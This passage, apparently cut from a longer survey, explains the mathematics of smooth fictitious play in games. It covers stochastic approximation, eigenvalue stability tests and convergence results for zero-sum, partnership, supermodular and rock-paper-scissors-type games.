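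### When the noise averages out

Actual play jumps around this average motion. Stochastic approximation, the theory of random processes whose steps shrink over time, explains when the jumps stop mattering. In round k, the difference between player 1's move and its expected value has variance at most 1/4, and it changes x by only 1/k of its size. The differences in separate rounds are uncorrelated, so their variances add. All the noise still to come after round t has a total variance of at most

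1/(4(t + 1)²) + 1/(4(t + 2)²) + …, which is less than 1/(4t).

The standard deviation of the noise is below 0.05 after 100 rounds and below 0.005 after 10,000. The steps 1/k add up to infinity, so the average motion can still carry play any distance. Noise averages out when the steps have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. If players keep giving extra weight to recent rounds, their steps never shrink and the noise persists.

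Small noise can still accumulate where the average motion is weak. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, illustrate this with a flow that runs clockwise around a circle and has a single rest point. Every path of the differential equation converges to that point, but in a noisy process, noise can push the process past it and into another circuit, so it may keep circling forever.

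For this reason, a proof of convergence has to rule out more than ordinary cycles. The limit set theorem in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1999) gives the exact requirement. With probability 1, the points that the frequencies approach again and again form a connected set that the differential equation carries onto itself, and no smaller part of the set attracts all the points near it. The whole circle in the example meets these conditions. The theorem requires the steepness of the responses to be bounded. Logit responses in a two-action game satisfy this because their slopes never exceed β|a|/4 and β|c|/4, but exact best responses do not.

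### The Jacobian of a two-action game

As before, let ay + b and cx + d be the players' gains from their first actions. Player 1's response depends only on y and player 2's only on x, so the Jacobian of the smooth best-response dynamics has −1 in both diagonal places. The other two entries are the response rates βa·x(1 − x) and βc·y(1 − y), whose product is the slope product S. The eigenvalue equation is then (μ + 1)² = S, and

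μ = −1 ± √S.

S has the same sign as ac. If S is negative, the eigenvalues are −1 ± i√|S|. Their real parts are −1 at every precision, so the equilibrium is stable and nearby paths spiral into it. If S lies between 0 and 1, both eigenvalues are negative and nearby paths approach the equilibrium without rotating. If S exceeds 1, one eigenvalue is positive and the equilibrium is unstable.

| Game and logit equilibrium | β | S | Eigenvalues |
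|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, (0.5, 0.5) | any | −β² | −1 ± iβ |
| Unequal matching pennies, (0.894, 0.313) | 1 | −0.41 | −1 ± 0.64i |
| Coordination game, (0.5, 0.5) | any | β²/4 | −1 ± β/2 |
| Coordination game, (0.929, 0.929) | 3 | 0.16 | −0.61, −1.39 |

In matching pennies, a higher precision β makes the spiral turn faster but does not slow its approach to the centre. If players instead replaced their strategies completely in every round, the eigenvalues would be ±iβ, and the centre would be unstable for β above 1.

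In the coordination game, the centre is stable only below β = 2, which is also where one equilibrium splits into three. Both changes happen when the slope product S at the centre passes 1. If player 1's frequency rises by a small amount, player 2 reacts, and player 1's reaction to that is S times the original rise, so the disturbance grows when S is above 1. When a game has three logit equilibria, none of them with S exactly 1, S is below 1 at the outer two and above 1 at the middle one, so the outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable. At the centre of the coordination game, a small deviation in which both players shift towards the same action grows when β is above 2, while one in which they shift towards opposite actions shrinks at the rate 1 + β/2.

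### Why learning cannot cycle

Eigenvalues describe the dynamics only near an equilibrium. The divergence of the dynamics, which is the rate at which x' changes with x plus the rate at which y' changes with y, gives a global result. Both rates are −1 because neither player responds to their own past, so the divergence is −2 at every point of the square and for every β. If the points of a region follow the equations for s units of clock time, the area they cover is multiplied by exp(−2s).

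If a path closed on itself, the points inside the loop would always fill the same region, because paths of a smooth differential equation cannot cross. The region's area would then stay constant, but it must shrink. The same argument rules out a loop made of several equilibria and the paths that join them.

Paths cannot leave the square, because the logit response probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and so the motion points inwards at every edge. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path that stays in a bounded region of the plane with finitely many rest points approaches a rest point, a closed path, or a loop of rest points and the paths joining them. Both kinds of loop have been ruled out, and a two-action game has at most three logit equilibria, so every path converges to an equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, every path in the square converges to it.

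This covers the borderline case S = 1, where the eigenvalue test is inconclusive. At β = 2, the coordination game has eigenvalues 0 and −2, but every path converges to (0.5, 0.5).

The proof fails if players also respond to their own population's past play. Then x' depends on x through the response as well, and the divergence can be positive. Kaniovski, Kryazhimskii and Young (1997), in *Learning Equilibria in Games Played by Heterogeneous Populations*, found that learning can cycle even in a two-action game if some members of each population imitate instead of best-responding.

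### Three convergence theorems

Fudenberg and Kreps proved convergence for two-action games whose only Nash equilibrium is fully mixed, such as both versions of matching pennies. They used a function that measures how far play is from equilibrium and falls along every path. Let a be positive and c negative, and let (x*, y*) be the logit equilibrium. Define

V(x, y) = ∫ (y* − q(u)) du + ∫ (p(v) − x*) dv,

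where u runs from x* to x and v from y* to y. Since q falls and p rises, V is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, where it is zero. Differentiating along a path and cancelling the product of the two responses leaves

V' = (q(x) − y*)(x − x*) − (p(y) − x*)(y − y*).

When x is above x*, player 2's response is below y*, so the first term is negative. When y is above y*, player 1's response is above x*, so subtracting the second product also lowers the total. The signs work out in the same way below the equilibrium. V therefore falls until play reaches the equilibrium. For logit players in matching pennies,

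V = [ln cosh(2β(x − 0.5)) + ln cosh(2β(y − 0.5))]/(4β),

and its level curves are nearly circles close to the centre, which every path crosses inwards.

In the random process, the expected change of V in round t + 1 is at most V'/(t + 1) plus a constant divided by (t + 1)². The terms in 1/(t + 1)² have a finite sum, so V converges. Its limit cannot be above zero, because V' would then stay below some negative number and, since the steps 1/(t + 1) add up to infinity, the expected decreases in V would too. Frequencies and choice probabilities therefore converge to the equilibrium with probability 1 from any initial beliefs. Fudenberg and Kreps assumed bounded shocks, whereas the shocks behind logit choice are unbounded, but the proof needs only a bounded density.

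In these results, play converges to the equilibrium of the game with payoff shocks. This can be far from the Nash equilibrium of the game without shocks, as in unequal matching pennies at β = 1. Later summaries often blur the distinction. Williams, for instance, describes play as converging to the Nash equilibrium in *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*.

Kaniovski and Young (1995), in *Learning dynamics in games with stochastic perturbations*, extended the result to all two-action games and to other sources of noise. Their players may know only part of what the other side has done, have variable payoffs, and make unexplained mistakes. If the noise is small, play converges with probability 1 to a point close to a stable Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed. But in the coordination game with β below 2, where the noise is larger, logit players converge to (0.5, 0.5), a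 mixed equilibrium that best-response learning would ordinarily leave.

Benaïm and Hirsch removed the restriction on the size of the noise and allowed a player's shocks to depend on both players' actions. Because the flow shrinks areas, the limit set in their theorem has no interior and encloses no region. It is therefore either a single equilibrium or, in exceptional games, an arc of equilibria. If there are finitely many equilibria, as with logit, play converges to one of them with probability 1.

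Benaïm and Hirsch also showed which equilibria play can converge to. Play has probability 0 of converging to an equilibrium with a positive eigenvalue if every pair of actions has positive probability there, as it always does under logit. Random moves keep pushing the frequencies off the equilibrium in the unstable direction, and the average motion then carries them further away. Robin Pemantle had proved the underlying theorem in 1990. Every stable equilibrium, even an inefficient one, has a positive probability of being the limit. At β = 3, play in the coordination game ends near (0.929, 0.929) or (0.071, 0.071), and by symmetry the two are equally likely if the players start without a history.

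Early rounds matter most. If both players' first-action frequencies are 0.929 after 1,000 rounds, both players would have to choose their second action about 1,320 times in a row to bring the frequencies down to 0.4. Such a run has a positive but negligible probability, whereas in round 3 a couple of second-action choices are enough.

The earlier example with gains 10y + 0.5 and 20x − 18 has only one Nash equilibrium, which is pure, so Fudenberg and Kreps's theorem does not apply. At β = 1, two of its three logit equilibria have slope products below 1 and are therefore stable. One of these is much worse for both players, and play may settle there permanently. A unique logit equilibrium would rule this out, but a unique Nash equilibrium is not enough.

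Smooth responses also prevent the persistent miscoordination possible under exact fictitious play, where players can mismatch in every round. If the two players' shocks are independent, Benaïm and Hirsch's results imply that the long-run share of each pair of actions is the product of the equilibrium probabilities. Players of the coordination game therefore match in half of all rounds when β is below 2, and in about 87% of rounds when β = 3. Some mismatches continue even at β = 3, because every pair of actions recurs infinitely often at a logit equilibrium.

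### How fast play settles

Let r be the largest real part among the eigenvalues at a stable equilibrium. Along the average motion, a small deviation shrinks like exp(rs) in clock time s, apart from any rotation. Since s is roughly ln t after t rounds, the deviation shrinks roughly like t^r.

| Game and logit equilibrium | β | r | Increase in rounds that cuts a deviation to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
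| Matching pennies, (0.5, 0.5) | any | −1 | 10 times |
| Coordination game, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.75 | 22 times |
| Coordination game, (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | 100 times |
| Coordination game, (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.25 | 10,000 times |
| Coordination game, (0.5, 0.5) | 1.8 | −0.1 | 10 billion times |
| Coordination game, (0.929, 0.929) | 3 | −0.61 | 45 times |

The two eigenvalues always average −1, so r is never below −1. The effect of a bad start in a two-action game therefore never fades faster than 1/t, the rate at which the early rounds lose weight in the record.

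Fresh noise sets a second limit. Each round adds variance of order 1/t² to the frequencies, and old variance fades like t to the power 2r. If r is below −0.5, the new noise dominates and the typical deviation is of order 1/√t, so that even matching pennies needs 100 times as many rounds to cut it to a tenth. If r is between −0.5 and 0, the old deviation fades more slowly than that and determines the speed. (At exactly −0.5, the typical deviation is of order √(ln t/t).)

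In matching pennies, the rotation leaves the size of a deviation unchanged, and after t rounds each frequency is about 0.5/√t away from 0.5, as it would be with a fair coin. In round 1,000 the deviation is about 0.016, and a player with β = 2 responds by choosing one action 53% of the time. An opponent who knew the rule and the history would win 53% of such rounds, but would win all of them under exact fictitious play.

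Convergence can be too slow to matter in practice. In the coordination game at β = 2, r is 0, and the difference m between the probabilities of the two actions follows m' = tanh(m) − m, or about −m³/3 when m is small. If both players have used the first action in nine of the first ten rounds, the average motion still puts that action's share of play at about 0.67 after a million rounds. Anyone who saw only that record would conclude that the players had settled on the first action.

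### Three players

Benaïm and Hirsch's last example, a three-player version of matching pennies that James Jordan devised in 1993, shows how much the results depend on having two players. Exact fictitious play fails to converge in this game. Each player has two actions and wins or loses one unit. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1.

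The only logit equilibrium has everyone at 0.5, at every precision, by the argument used for two players, since a rise in player 1's probability of the first action still comes back round as a fall. Each response has slope β or −β at the equilibrium, so the eigenvalue equation is (μ + 1)³ = −β³, with the solutions

−1 − β and −1 + β/2 ± iβ√3/2.

With two players, the responses turn a deviation from equilibrium by 90 degrees, which neither enlarges nor reduces it. With three players the turn is less than 90 degrees, so the responses partly push play away from the equilibrium. The three-player equilibrium is unstable when β > 2, and play then converges to it with probability 0. Because there is no other equilibrium, the probability that play converges at all is also 0.

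Benaïm and Hirsch proved that the frequencies approach a closed orbit instead. The area argument doesn't rule this out, because a divergence of −3 shrinks volumes and a closed curve in three dimensions encloses no volume. They also proved that play converges with probability 1 if the difference between a player's two payoff shocks has a density below 1/2 everywhere between −2 and 2, and they left open the cases that neither theorem covers. For logit, the density is highest at zero, where it equals β/4, so play converges for β < 2 and fails to converge for β > 2, which leaves only β = 2 undecided.

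A longer chain of n players, in which each player tries to match the next and the last tries to differ from the first, has the eigenvalue equation (μ + 1)ⁿ = −βⁿ. The equilibrium becomes unstable at β = 1/cos(π/n), which is 1.41 for four players and 1.05 for ten. For two players, the cosine is zero, so the threshold is infinite.

Just above β = 2, one circuit of the three-player orbit takes about 3.6 units of clock time. The round number grows by a factor of about 38 over each circuit, so a circuit that starts in round 100 finishes around round 3,800, and the next one finishes around round 140,000. The frequencies look almost stationary for thousands of rounds, but they never settle.

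## Games with three or more actions: which equilibria are stable, 2000 to 2009

When a two-action game has only one logit equilibrium, smooth fictitious play converges to it, but a unique equilibrium can be unstable when each player has three actions. With three actions, each mixed strategy takes two numbers to describe, so the smooth best-response dynamics are four-dimensional. The area argument that rules out cycles in the two-dimensional dynamics of two-action games does not apply.

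### The Jacobian for any number of actions

Let (x, y) be a logit equilibrium, and let ξ and η be small deviations of the two players' strategies from it. The entries of each deviation sum to zero, because probabilities sum to 1. Player 2's deviation η changes player 1's expected payoffs by Aη, and the derivative of the logit response turns this into a change of βQ₁Aη in player 1's response, where Q₁ = Diag(x) − xx′. In the same way, player 2's response changes by βQ₂Bξ, where Q₂ = Diag(y) − yy′. The Jacobian of the smooth best-response dynamics is therefore

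J = βQH − I, with Q = [Q₁ 0; 0 Q₂] and H = [0 A; B 0],

where each entry of Q and H is a block and I is the identity matrix. If ν is an eigenvalue of QH, then βν − 1 is an eigenvalue of J. The equilibrium is stable if every ν has a real part below 1/β and unstable if any ν has a real part above 1/β.

An eigenvalue ν of QH satisfies Q₁Aη = νξ and Q₂Bξ = νη. Multiplying the first equation by ν and substituting the second gives

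Q₁AQ₂Bξ = ν²ξ.

So the nonzero eigenvalues of QH are the positive and negative square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues of Q₁AQ₂B. This product describes how a deviation by player 1 affects player 2 and then feeds back to player 1. When each player has two actions, the product's only relevant eigenvalue is S/β², where S is the slope product, and the Jacobian has eigenvalues −1 ± √S. When each player has three actions, there are two values of ν² and four eigenvalues.

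### Rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's game

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a tie pays 0, so

A = B = [0 −1 1; 1 0 −1; −1 1 0].

If both players choose each action with probability 1/3, all actions earn the same, so this is a logit equilibrium at every β. At equal probabilities, Q₁ and Q₂ simply multiply any deviation by 1/3. The matrix A sends a deviation (η₁, η₂, η₃) to (η₃ − η₂, η₁ − η₃, η₂ − η₁). In the plane of deviations that sum to zero, this is a quarter turn that also lengthens the deviation by a factor of √3. Two quarter turns reverse a deviation, so Q₁AQ₂B multiplies it by −3/9, or −1/3. The eigenvalues ν are ±i/√3, and those of the Jacobian are

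−1 ± iβ/√3,

each occurring twice. The real part is −1 at every precision, as in matching pennies, so the equilibrium is always stable.

In Shapley's game, where exact fictitious play cycles, both matrices are [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0]. Such a matrix sends (η₁, η₂, η₃) to (η₂, η₃, η₁), which turns a deviation by 120 degrees and leaves its length unchanged. After two turns, the loop has rotated the deviation by 240 degrees and multiplied it by 1/9. A complex number whose square has an angle of 240 degrees has an angle of 120 or 300 degrees, so the eigenvalues ν have length 1/3 and real parts of −1/6 and 1/6. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are

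−1 − β/6 ± iβ/(2√3) and −1 + β/6 ± iβ/(2√3).

The equilibrium is unstable when β exceeds 6, because the second pair of eigenvalues then has a positive real part. At β = 6, a player is about 1.8 times as likely to choose an action as another whose expected payoff is 0.1 lower.

Shapley's game has only one logit equilibrium at every β, the one in which both players choose all three actions with equal probability. The expected payoffs are (y₂, y₃, y₁) for player 1 and (x₂, x₃, x₁) for player 2, and logit gives higher probability to actions with higher expected payoffs. If x₁ > x₂ at an equilibrium, then y₂ > y₃, so x₃ > x₁, so y₁ > y₂, and so x₂ > x₃. This gives the contradiction x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁. Assuming x₁ < x₂ leads to a contradiction in the same way, so each player's three probabilities must be equal. By Benaïm and Hirsch's instability theorem, smooth fictitious play has probability 0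 of converging to this equilibrium when β > 6, and since there is no other equilibrium, it has probability 0 of converging at all. Just above the threshold, a small deviation circles the equilibrium at the same pace as in three-player matching pennies, so each circuit again multiplies the number of rounds by about 38.

Williams proved Fudenberg and Kreps's 1993 conjecture that smooth fictitious play would not converge in Shapley's game. In his proof all four eigenvalues turn positive together. In fact only two do, but his logit threshold of β = 6 is correct. For normally distributed shocks, he finds instability when their standard deviation is below 0.082, but the correct threshold is 3/(8√π), or about 0.212. At equal payoffs, normal shocks with standard deviation σ multiply a deviation in payoffs by 3/(4√π σ), where logit multiplies it by β/3, and the equilibrium is unstable when this multiplier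 exceeds 2. The corrected threshold is almost the same amount of noise as in the logit case, since the shocks behind logit choice have a standard deviation of 0.214 at β = 6.

Shapley's game is rock-paper-scissors with the actions renamed and a payoff of 0 rather than −1 for a loss. If a win gives a payoff of 1 and a loss −l, the equal-probability equilibrium becomes unstable at β = 6/|1 − l|. The threshold is 6 for l = 0, 12 for l = 0.5 and 60 for l = 0.9, and there is none for l = 1, where the game is zero-sum.

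### Why zero-sum games are always stable

Hofbauer and Hopkins (2005) proved that every rescaled zero-sum game has exactly one logit equilibrium at each precision, and that every path of the smooth best-response dynamics converges to it. The stability of equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is a special case of this result.

A game is a rescaled zero-sum game if the two players' payoffs can be multiplied by positive weights so that their sum in each cell equals a term that depends only on player 1's action plus a term that depends only on player 2's. In unequal matching pennies, weights of 1 for player 1 and 5 for player 2 work. Rock-paper-scissors with a private cost of 0.2 for playing rock is also in this class, although its payoffs no longer sum to zero. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a constant is equivalent to changing that player's precision, so the theorem also covers players with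 different precisions.

The proof uses a function that falls along every path. For a zero-sum game, it adds up what each player could gain in the modified game, the one with entropy bonuses, by moving from the current strategy to the logit best response:

V(x, y) = [max over z of (z·Ay + H(z)/β) − x·Ay − H(x)/β] + [max over w of (w·Bx + H(w)/β) − y·Bx − H(y)/β].

V is never negative and equals zero exactly at the logit equilibria. The terms x·Ay and y·Bx cancel because the game is zero-sum. The rest is strictly convex, since a maximum of linear functions is convex and −H is strictly convex. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, so the game has at most one equilibrium. In a rescaled game, a suitable weight on the second bracket makes the products cancel except for terms linear in x and y.

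With the logit formula for the responses p = p(y) and q = q(x), V becomes

V = (1/β)[Σ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/pᵢ) + Σ yⱼ ln(yⱼ/qⱼ)],

and its rate of change along a path is

V′ = −V − (1/β)[Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ) + Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/yⱼ)].

Each sum is a relative entropy, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. V therefore falls at least as fast as exp(−s) in clock time s, in a game of any size. For example, suppose β = 1 in rock-paper-scissors, player 1 has played rock 60% of the time and the other two actions 20% each, and player 2 has played all three equally often. Player 1 could then gain 0.148 in the modified game and player 2 0.053. V is 0.201 and is falling at a rate of 0.40.

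V falls at least as fast as 1/t along the average motion, where t is the number of rounds. In some zero-sum games, the duality gap of exact fictitious play shrinks far more slowly than 1/t. But smooth fictitious play approaches the logit equilibrium, which generally differs from the Nash equilibrium.

The eigenvalues lead to the same conclusion near the equilibrium. In a zero-sum game B = −A′, so Q₁AQ₂B = −Q₁(AQ₂A′). Q₁ and AQ₂A′ are both symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so their product has only real, nonnegative eigenvalues. Every ν² is therefore zero or negative, every ν is zero or purely imaginary, and all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have real part −1. As a result, a small deviation fades at the same rate in a zero-sum game with 100 actions as in matching pennies.

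These results concern the average motion, but actual play is random. Hofbauer and Sandholm used the theory behind Benaïm and Hirsch's limit set theorem to prove that smooth fictitious play itself converges with probability 1 in zero-sum games. Theirs was the first proof of convergence for any class of games with more than two actions per player.

### Partnership games converge, but not to a single point

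In a partnership game, both players receive the same payoff in every cell. The function that controls learning now rises instead of falling:

U(x, y) = x·Ay + H(x)/β + H(y)/β.

The critical points of U, where no small change in either player's strategy has a first-order effect on U, are exactly the logit equilibria. Along a path, each player moves towards a strategy that would raise U given what the other is doing, so U keeps rising and the path approaches the set of equilibria. Hofbauer and Hopkins proved this convergence for every rescaled partnership game and every precision. A path cannot cycle, because U would have to fall back to its starting value.

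But U need not be concave, so it can have several local maxima, and different starting points can lead to different equilibria. Suppose two players choose among three actions and get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Here Q₁AQ₂B multiplies a deviation by 1/9, so ν is ±1/3 and the eigenvalues at the equal-probability equilibrium are −1 ± β/3. That equilibrium becomes unstable at β = 3, but other equilibria already appear at a β of about 2.75. At β = 2.8, the equal-probability equilibrium is stable, and so are three others in which both players choose the same favourite action about 70% of the time. In the two-action coordination game, the new equilibria appear exactly when the equal-probability equilibrium becomes unstable.

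A rising function does not by itself guarantee that a random process converges, because small shocks could in principle carry play around a loop of rest points. Hofbauer and Sandholm ruled this out with Sard's theorem, which states that a sufficiently smooth U takes only a negligible set of values at its critical points. Logit meets the smoothness requirement. If no eigenvalue at any equilibrium has a real part of zero, smooth fictitious play converges with probability 1 to one of the stable equilibria. Their result holds for any number of players with identical payoffs.

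At high precision, the stable equilibria are near pure Nash equilibria. Hofbauer and Hopkins showed that the smoothed equilibrium near an isolated, fully mixed Nash equilibrium of a rescaled partnership game is unstable once the noise is small enough, because the eigenvalues ν come in real pairs of opposite sign. For logit, they also covered mixed equilibria that leave some actions unused. The probability of an unused action falls exponentially as β grows, so β times its entries in Q tends to zero and the action drops out of the stability test in the limit. Near a pure equilibrium where each player strictly prefers their equilibrium action, the logit equilibrium is stable at high β because all of βQ tends to zero and every eigenvalue approaches −1.

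### The zero trace and the converse theorem

Nearly every two-action game is a rescaled zero-sum game if ac is negative, or a rescaled partnership game if ac is positive. Both classes are much rarer among larger games. A game with n actions for one player and m for the other must satisfy (n − 1)(m − 1) − 1 separate equations to belong to either class. That is zero equations when each player has two actions, three when each has three, and 80 when each has ten. Shapley's game belongs to neither class.

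Hofbauer and Hopkins's third main theorem is the converse of their result on zero-sum games. If an isolated, fully mixed Nash equilibrium has a stable smoothed equilibrium near it for every form of smoothing, however small the noise, then the game is a rescaled zero-sum game.

The diagonal blocks of QH are zero because neither player responds to their own past play. Its trace, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, is therefore zero. If any eigenvalue has a nonzero real part, some eigenvalue must have a positive real part. When β is large enough, that eigenvalue outweighs the −1 in the Jacobian and makes the equilibrium unstable. So a fully mixed equilibrium can remain stable as the noise vanishes only if every eigenvalue ν of QH is purely imaginary or zero.

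The rest of the proof shows that in any game outside the class, some smoothing breaks this condition. Smoothing by other costs than entropy replaces the logit matrices Q₁ and Q₂ by other symmetric matrices. These can be any that raise the probability, on balance, of actions whose payoffs have risen. Suppose there are deviations ξ and η with

ξ·Aη > 0 and η·Bξ > 0,

so that player 2's deviation makes player 1's deviation profitable, and vice versa. The vectors Aη and ξ are then less than 90 degrees apart, and some permissible Q₁ maps the first exactly onto the second. A permissible Q₂ likewise maps Bξ onto η. With these matrices, QH leaves the pair (ξ, η) unchanged, so it has the eigenvalue 1, and the equilibrium is unstable when β > 1. In Shapley's game, one such pair is ξ = (1, −1, 0) and η = (−1, 1, 0), for which both products are 1.

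If a pair of deviations makes both products negative, reversing ξ makes both positive. So no pair makes both products positive only if the two never have the same sign. In that case, they must be zero for the same deviations, because if only one were zero, a slight change in the deviations could give it either sign while the other kept its sign. For expressions of this kind, this means that one product is a fixed negative multiple of the other, which is the condition for a rescaled zero-sum game.

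### Stable under some smoothings or under all

Ellison and Fudenberg (2000), in *Learning purified mixed equilibria*, asked which equilibria are stable under at least some smoothing. In their model, members of two large populations meet at random and know how often each action occurs in the other population. Their fixed differences in taste act as payoff shocks. For games with three actions each, Ellison and Fudenberg characterised stability and found that it often depends on how tastes are distributed. According to Hofbauer and Hopkins, a Monte Carlo experiment by Ellison and Fudenberg suggested that a significant share of the games with mixed equilibria have one that is stable under some smoothing. Learning can therefore lead to complicated mixed equilibria outside zero-sum games, but whether it does may depend on unknown details of people's tastes.

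The following game shows how much depends on these details. Each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second | Player 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first | 1, −3 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: second | 0, 2 | 1, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: third | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

The game's only Nash equilibrium gives every action probability 1/3, which is also a logit equilibrium at every β. The game is not a rescaled zero-sum game, because the first two rows and columns require a weight of 1/5 on player 2's payoffs, while the first and third require 1/2. Even so, the eigenvalues of Q₁AQ₂B, −5/9 and −1/9, are both negative. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are −1 ± 0.75iβ and −1 ± 0.33iβ, so the equilibrium is stable under logit at every β.

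Now let the players be two populations with stronger tastes. A third of population 1 always plays the second action, and the rest choose between the first and third by the logit rule. A third of population 2 always plays the first action, and the rest choose between the second and third by the same rule. Equal shares are still an equilibrium. If the share of population 1 playing the first action rises by a, with the third falling by the same amount, population 2's second action becomes better than its third by a. If the share of population 2 playing the second action rises by b, with the third falling by the same amount, population 1's first action becomes better than its third by b. The free members are in effect playing a coordination game. Each population's response has slope β/6, so the slope product is β²/36 and the equilibrium is unstable when β > 6. The eigenvalues barely change if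 the members who always play one action instead have very strong but finite tastes for it, so the instability does not depend on anyone ignoring payoffs.

Strong tastes can also stabilise an equilibrium. If a different third of each population strongly prefers each action in Shapley's game, the share playing each action hardly reacts to small changes in beliefs, and the equilibrium becomes stable. Hofbauer and Hopkins cite a 2003 working paper in which William Sandholm showed more generally that any mixed equilibrium can be stable if the range of permitted smoothings is broad enough. Sandholm's *Evolution in Bayesian games II* (2007) gives simple sufficient conditions for stability and instability.

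The "stable for some" standard excludes almost nothing unless the permitted kinds of noise are limited. The "stable for all" standard requires no knowledge of the noise, but among games with fully mixed equilibria, only the rescaled zero-sum games meet it. Hofbauer and Hopkins prefer this stricter standard because people's payoff disturbances are even harder to observe than their learning rules. Their theorem allows for all cost functions, including those that no random shocks can produce. They conjecture that it also holds when only random shocks are allowed, and they know of no counterexample.

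Neither standard determines stability under logit, where the equilibrium probabilities fix the matrices Q₁ and Q₂. Rescaled zero-sum games are always stable, but other games can be too, as the game in the table shows. An equilibrium can also be stable under logit even if some other smoothing makes it unstable. When each player has three actions, let T be the sum and D the product of the two relevant eigenvalues of Q₁AQ₂B at a fully mixed Nash equilibrium. If T < 0, D > 0 and T² > 4D, both eigenvalues are real and negative, and they remain so after a small change in the payoffs. The condition for stability therefore holds in a whole region of games outside zero-sum games, even as β grows without limit. If either eigenvalue is positive or not real, the logit equilibrium is unstable when β is high enough.

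Many symmetric games fail this test. If A = B and both players have the same precision and play the same mix, then Q₁AQ₂B is the square of Q₁A, so each eigenvalue of Q₁A appears in QH with both signs. QH then has an eigenvalue with a positive real part unless all the eigenvalues of Q₁A are purely imaginary, as in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. Ellison and Fudenberg found the same instability for three actions when the two populations' tastes satisfy a balance condition, and Hofbauer and Hopkins extended the result to any number of actions.

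### Games in which actions reinforce each other

Learning is also orderly in supermodular games. In these games, each player's actions can be ranked from low to high, and the gain from moving to a higher action increases when the opponent moves to a higher action. Two firms that sell similar goods often play such a game, since a price rise by one makes a price rise by the other more attractive.

Hofbauer and Sandholm compare mixed strategies by how much probability they place above each action in the order. If player 2's strategy shifts upwards in this sense, so does player 1's logit response, and any two paths of the dynamics that start out ordered stay ordered. The proof requires that raising one action's payoff lowers the probability of every other action. This is true for logit and for all random shocks, but not for every cost function, so the theorem applies to fewer kinds of smoothing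 than the one on zero-sum games.

A supermodular game has a lowest and a highest logit equilibrium. If they are the same, the equilibrium is unique and smooth fictitious play converges to it with probability 1. If they differ, almost every path of the smooth best-response dynamics still converges to some equilibrium. The exceptions start on surfaces that separate the regions from which play reaches different equilibria. This result leaves open whether smooth fictitious play, which is random, could stay near such a surface when the dynamics have more than two dimensions, as they do when each player has three actions.

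Paths on such a surface can cycle. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's example, five or more players stand in a ring, and each chooses between two actions and gets 1 for matching the next player. With five players and logit responses, nearly all paths on the separating surface approach a closed orbit when β is above about 6.5. But any push off the surface sends play towards one of the two equilibria in which most players choose the same action. In *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, Echenique and Edlin (2004) proved that mixed equilibria in these games are unstable under a broad class of learning rules, provided that each player's incentive to choose a higher action strictly increases with the others' actions.

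### Players who discount the past

Williams kept the step size η constant instead of letting it shrink like 1/t, so the latest move always has weight η and the weight of an older move decays exponentially. The average motion of beliefs follows the same differential equation, so the eigenvalue test for stability as η becomes small is unchanged. But beliefs keep fluctuating around a stable equilibrium instead of settling with probability 1, and the range of the fluctuations narrows as η shrinks.

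Over a long enough time, a run of unusual shocks moves beliefs from one stable equilibrium to another. Williams calculated the most likely route for each escape and a number V that is larger when the escape is less likely. The average waiting time grows like exp(V/η). If one equilibrium is much harder to leave than the rest, beliefs spend nearly all their time near it when η is small. In symmetric two-action coordination games, Williams found that this is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

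He also studied a game with three actions each in which both players get 6, 7 or 8 for matching on the first, second or third action. A player who chooses the second action gets 5 if the opponent chooses either of the others. A player who chooses the third gets 5 against the second, and all other mismatches give 0. At β = 10, the barrier to moving from the second equilibrium to the third is 4.6, while the barrier to the opposite move is 11.7. At η = 0.5, the wait to leave the third equilibrium for the second is therefore roughly a million times as long as the wait for the opposite move, apart from a constant factor. Beliefs spend most of their time near the third equilibrium, which has the highest payoffs.

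H. Peyton Young had studied the same game in 1993 with a different kind of noise, in which people occasionally choose an action at random, and his method selects the second equilibrium. With that noise, the easiest way to leave the third equilibrium is for the opponent to play the first action by mistake several times. Under logit, the opponent almost never chooses that action near the third equilibrium because its payoff there is so low. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether people make a mistake less often when it lowers their payoff more.

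### Average play when beliefs cycle

Discounting has a further effect when the only equilibrium is unstable. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, studied a single large population whose members meet at random, in games that generalise rock-paper-scissors. One of their examples has the payoff matrix

A = [0 −3 1; 1 0 −2; −3 1 0],

in which losses are larger than wins. The only Nash equilibrium is (9, 10, 13)/32, or about (0.28, 0.31, 0.41), and it pays −17/32.

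With one population, a single vector x describes everyone's play, and the Jacobian of the smooth dynamics is βQ₁A − I. People now respond to the record of their own population, so the trace of Q₁A no longer has to be zero. If every action pays 0 against itself, the trace is −x·Ax, which is minus the equilibrium payoff. If that payoff is negative, the trace is positive, so some eigenvalue of Q₁A has a positive real part and the equilibrium is unstable at high precision. If losses are smaller than wins, the payoff is positive and the equilibrium is stable. With two separate players, the equilibrium is unstable in both cases if the game is symmetric and precision is high enough.

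Under exact best responses, x moves straight towards action 1 while that action is the best response. Because action 1 pays 0 against itself, its expected payoff shrinks towards zero in proportion to exp(−s). The same holds for the other two actions. The highest available payoff therefore approaches zero, but at the Nash equilibrium it is −17/32, so play cannot settle there. In this example, play approaches a triangle with corners at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.22, 0.67, 0.11) and (0.08, 0.23, 0.69).

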